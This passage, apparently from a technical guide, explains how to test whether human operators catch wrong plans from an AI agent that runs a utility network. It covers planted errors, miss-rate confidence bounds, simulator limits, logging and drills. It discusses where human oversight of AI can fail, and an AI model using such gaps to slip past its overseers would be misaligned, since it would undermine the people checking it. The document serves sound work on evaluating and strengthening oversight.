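The engineer then varies the conditions. For example, half the wrong plans could arrive on a quiet evening and half during a storm, and in each setting operators could have 4 minutes to decide on half the plans and 15 minutes on the other half. If operators catch nearly every wrong plan on the quiet evening with 15 minutes and very few in the storm with 4, averaging the two rates would hide how many they miss in the storm.

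To find out which functions help, the engineer compares the full system with versions that each lack one function. Testing every combination of five functions would take 32 versions, but removing one at a time takes only six, including the full system.

| Function | Version for comparison | Result to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The operator has to watch the agent's status screen | Share of problems noticed before the last time to decide |
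| Inspect | The screen shows only the plan and its expected final state | Share of bad plans refused, and of good ones |
| Choose | The agent offers one recommended plan | Quality of the plan that takes effect |
| Limit | The operator has to remember the repair crew | Number of approved plans that endanger it |
| Interrupt | One stop button, with no safe points marked | State of the network two minutes after a halt |

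Each operator should work with several versions, in varying order and with different but equally difficult errors, so that practice doesn't favour whichever version comes last. Two further runs provide useful baselines, one in which operators work without the agent and one in which the simulator carries out every plan automatically. If as many harmful plans take effect when operators review them as in the automatic run, the operators' approval adds no protection, however carefully they seem to work.

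### How many errors are enough

Suppose operators refuse all 30 planted wrong plans. This looks like proof that the oversight works, but operators who miss a fair number of errors could also get through 30 by luck. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

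$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 30 trials, the exact value is 9.5 percent, so the company can claim only that its operators probably miss fewer than about one wrong plan in ten.

| Wrong plans planted | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

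If an agent produces 1,000 plans a year and 2 percent are wrong, about two wrong plans a year would take effect at a miss rate of 9.5 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those plans would do, so the company should report misses that could cause a blackout separately from those that would only cost money.

The formula assumes independent trials, but ten errors shown to the same operator provide less information than ten shown to different people. It is therefore much better to test many operators briefly than a few at length. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of errors per operator and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With $\rho = 0.2$, 30 errors shown to three operators count as about 11, and the upper limit rises from 9.5 to 24 percent. If 15 operators see two errors each,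 the 30 count as 25, and the limit is about 11 percent.

Comparing two versions of the system takes even more data. If a new display cut the true miss rate from 30 to 15 percent, a test would need about 120 wrong plans with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

It is hard to include this many errors and keep the test realistic. If only one plan in 20 is wrong, 30 errors require 600 plans, or 40 for each of 15 operators, which is feasible over a few sessions. But 120 errors would require 2,400 plans for each version, which is hardly feasible. Making one plan in four wrong would cut this to 480, but it would also put operators on their guard. The company should therefore run two tests. It can use one with many wrong plans to compare designs, since the extra vigilance affects all versions, and one with few to estimate how many errors operators would really miss.

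### What a simulator cannot show

Even one wrong plan in 20 may be far more than operators will see from a good agent. People being tested in a simulator also have good reason to expect trouble, whereas an operator at four in the morning, after eight months of sound advice, has little reason to expect the next plan to be wrong. In the formaldehyde experiment, the fault in the simpler scenarios began 60 seconds after the start, and the sessions lasted 15 to 18 minutes, which was too short for participants to get bored or lose a skill.

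A simulator test therefore probably overstates how attentive operators will be in service. It could understate how well oversight works in other ways, because operators may take more care when a real city depends on them, or may have colleagues nearby who notice the problem. The company has to keep measuring oversight after the agent enters service.

Logs are the easiest source of evidence to obtain. The system should record what the screen showed, how much time remained, which checks the operator opened, what the operator decided and why, and how the network behaved afterwards. Engineers can then rerun simulations of a random sample of approved and refused plans, using the measurements that came in later. The sample should be random because reviewing only the plans that caused trouble would miss bad plans that happened to do no harm.

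Trends in the logs can give an early warning that operators may be relying on the agent too much. For example, the typical checking time might fall from 90 seconds to 15 within six months, and operators might rarely open the separate simulation tool any more. But they may simply have become familiar with the agent's plans. Planting errors in the next drill can help distinguish the two explanations.

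Such logs need to be planned so that they can be analysed. Amazu and colleagues note that plants store records of operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that the way one gas company recorded its data made analysis difficult. They also cite research in which models estimated operators' workload from speech and system data with 61 percent accuracy for crews and about 72 percent for single operators. That may be accurate enough to show that a control room has a problem, but not to judge one person's workload on a single shift.

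Wrong plans also arise too rarely in live operation. At 20 a year, collecting 30 takes 18 months, and engineers may never recognise some of them. Regular drills with planted errors provide more cases. If 15 operators each face two planted errors every six months, the company has 120 trials after two years. If the operators catch every error, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2.5 percent, before any correction for testing the same people repeatedly. These trials can be counted together only while the agent, the screens and the procedures stay much the same, so the count should start again after a major retraining of the agent.

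Planting errors in the live control room would be more realistic, but it is hard to justify for urgent decisions, where a fake problem could distract operators from a real one. It might be acceptable for day-ahead plans if the execution program blocks the planted plan and the operator learns that it was a test immediately after deciding.

Periods of manual operation can test operators' skills as well as give them practice. For a few hours every month, the operators could run the network themselves while the agent keeps working out plans without displaying them. Engineers would then compare the two sets of decisions to see whether the operators' skills are holding up against the baseline, and where their judgement differs from the agent's when they haven't seen its advice. The agent should still raise an alarm if the network is in danger.

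The company should decide before testing which results require action, because once a control room depends on the agent, there will be strong pressure to explain away a bad result. For example, if the agent acts unless operators veto it, the company could restrict it to giving advice when operators miss more than three of 30 planted errors, or when their unaided performance falls below the baseline by a set amount.
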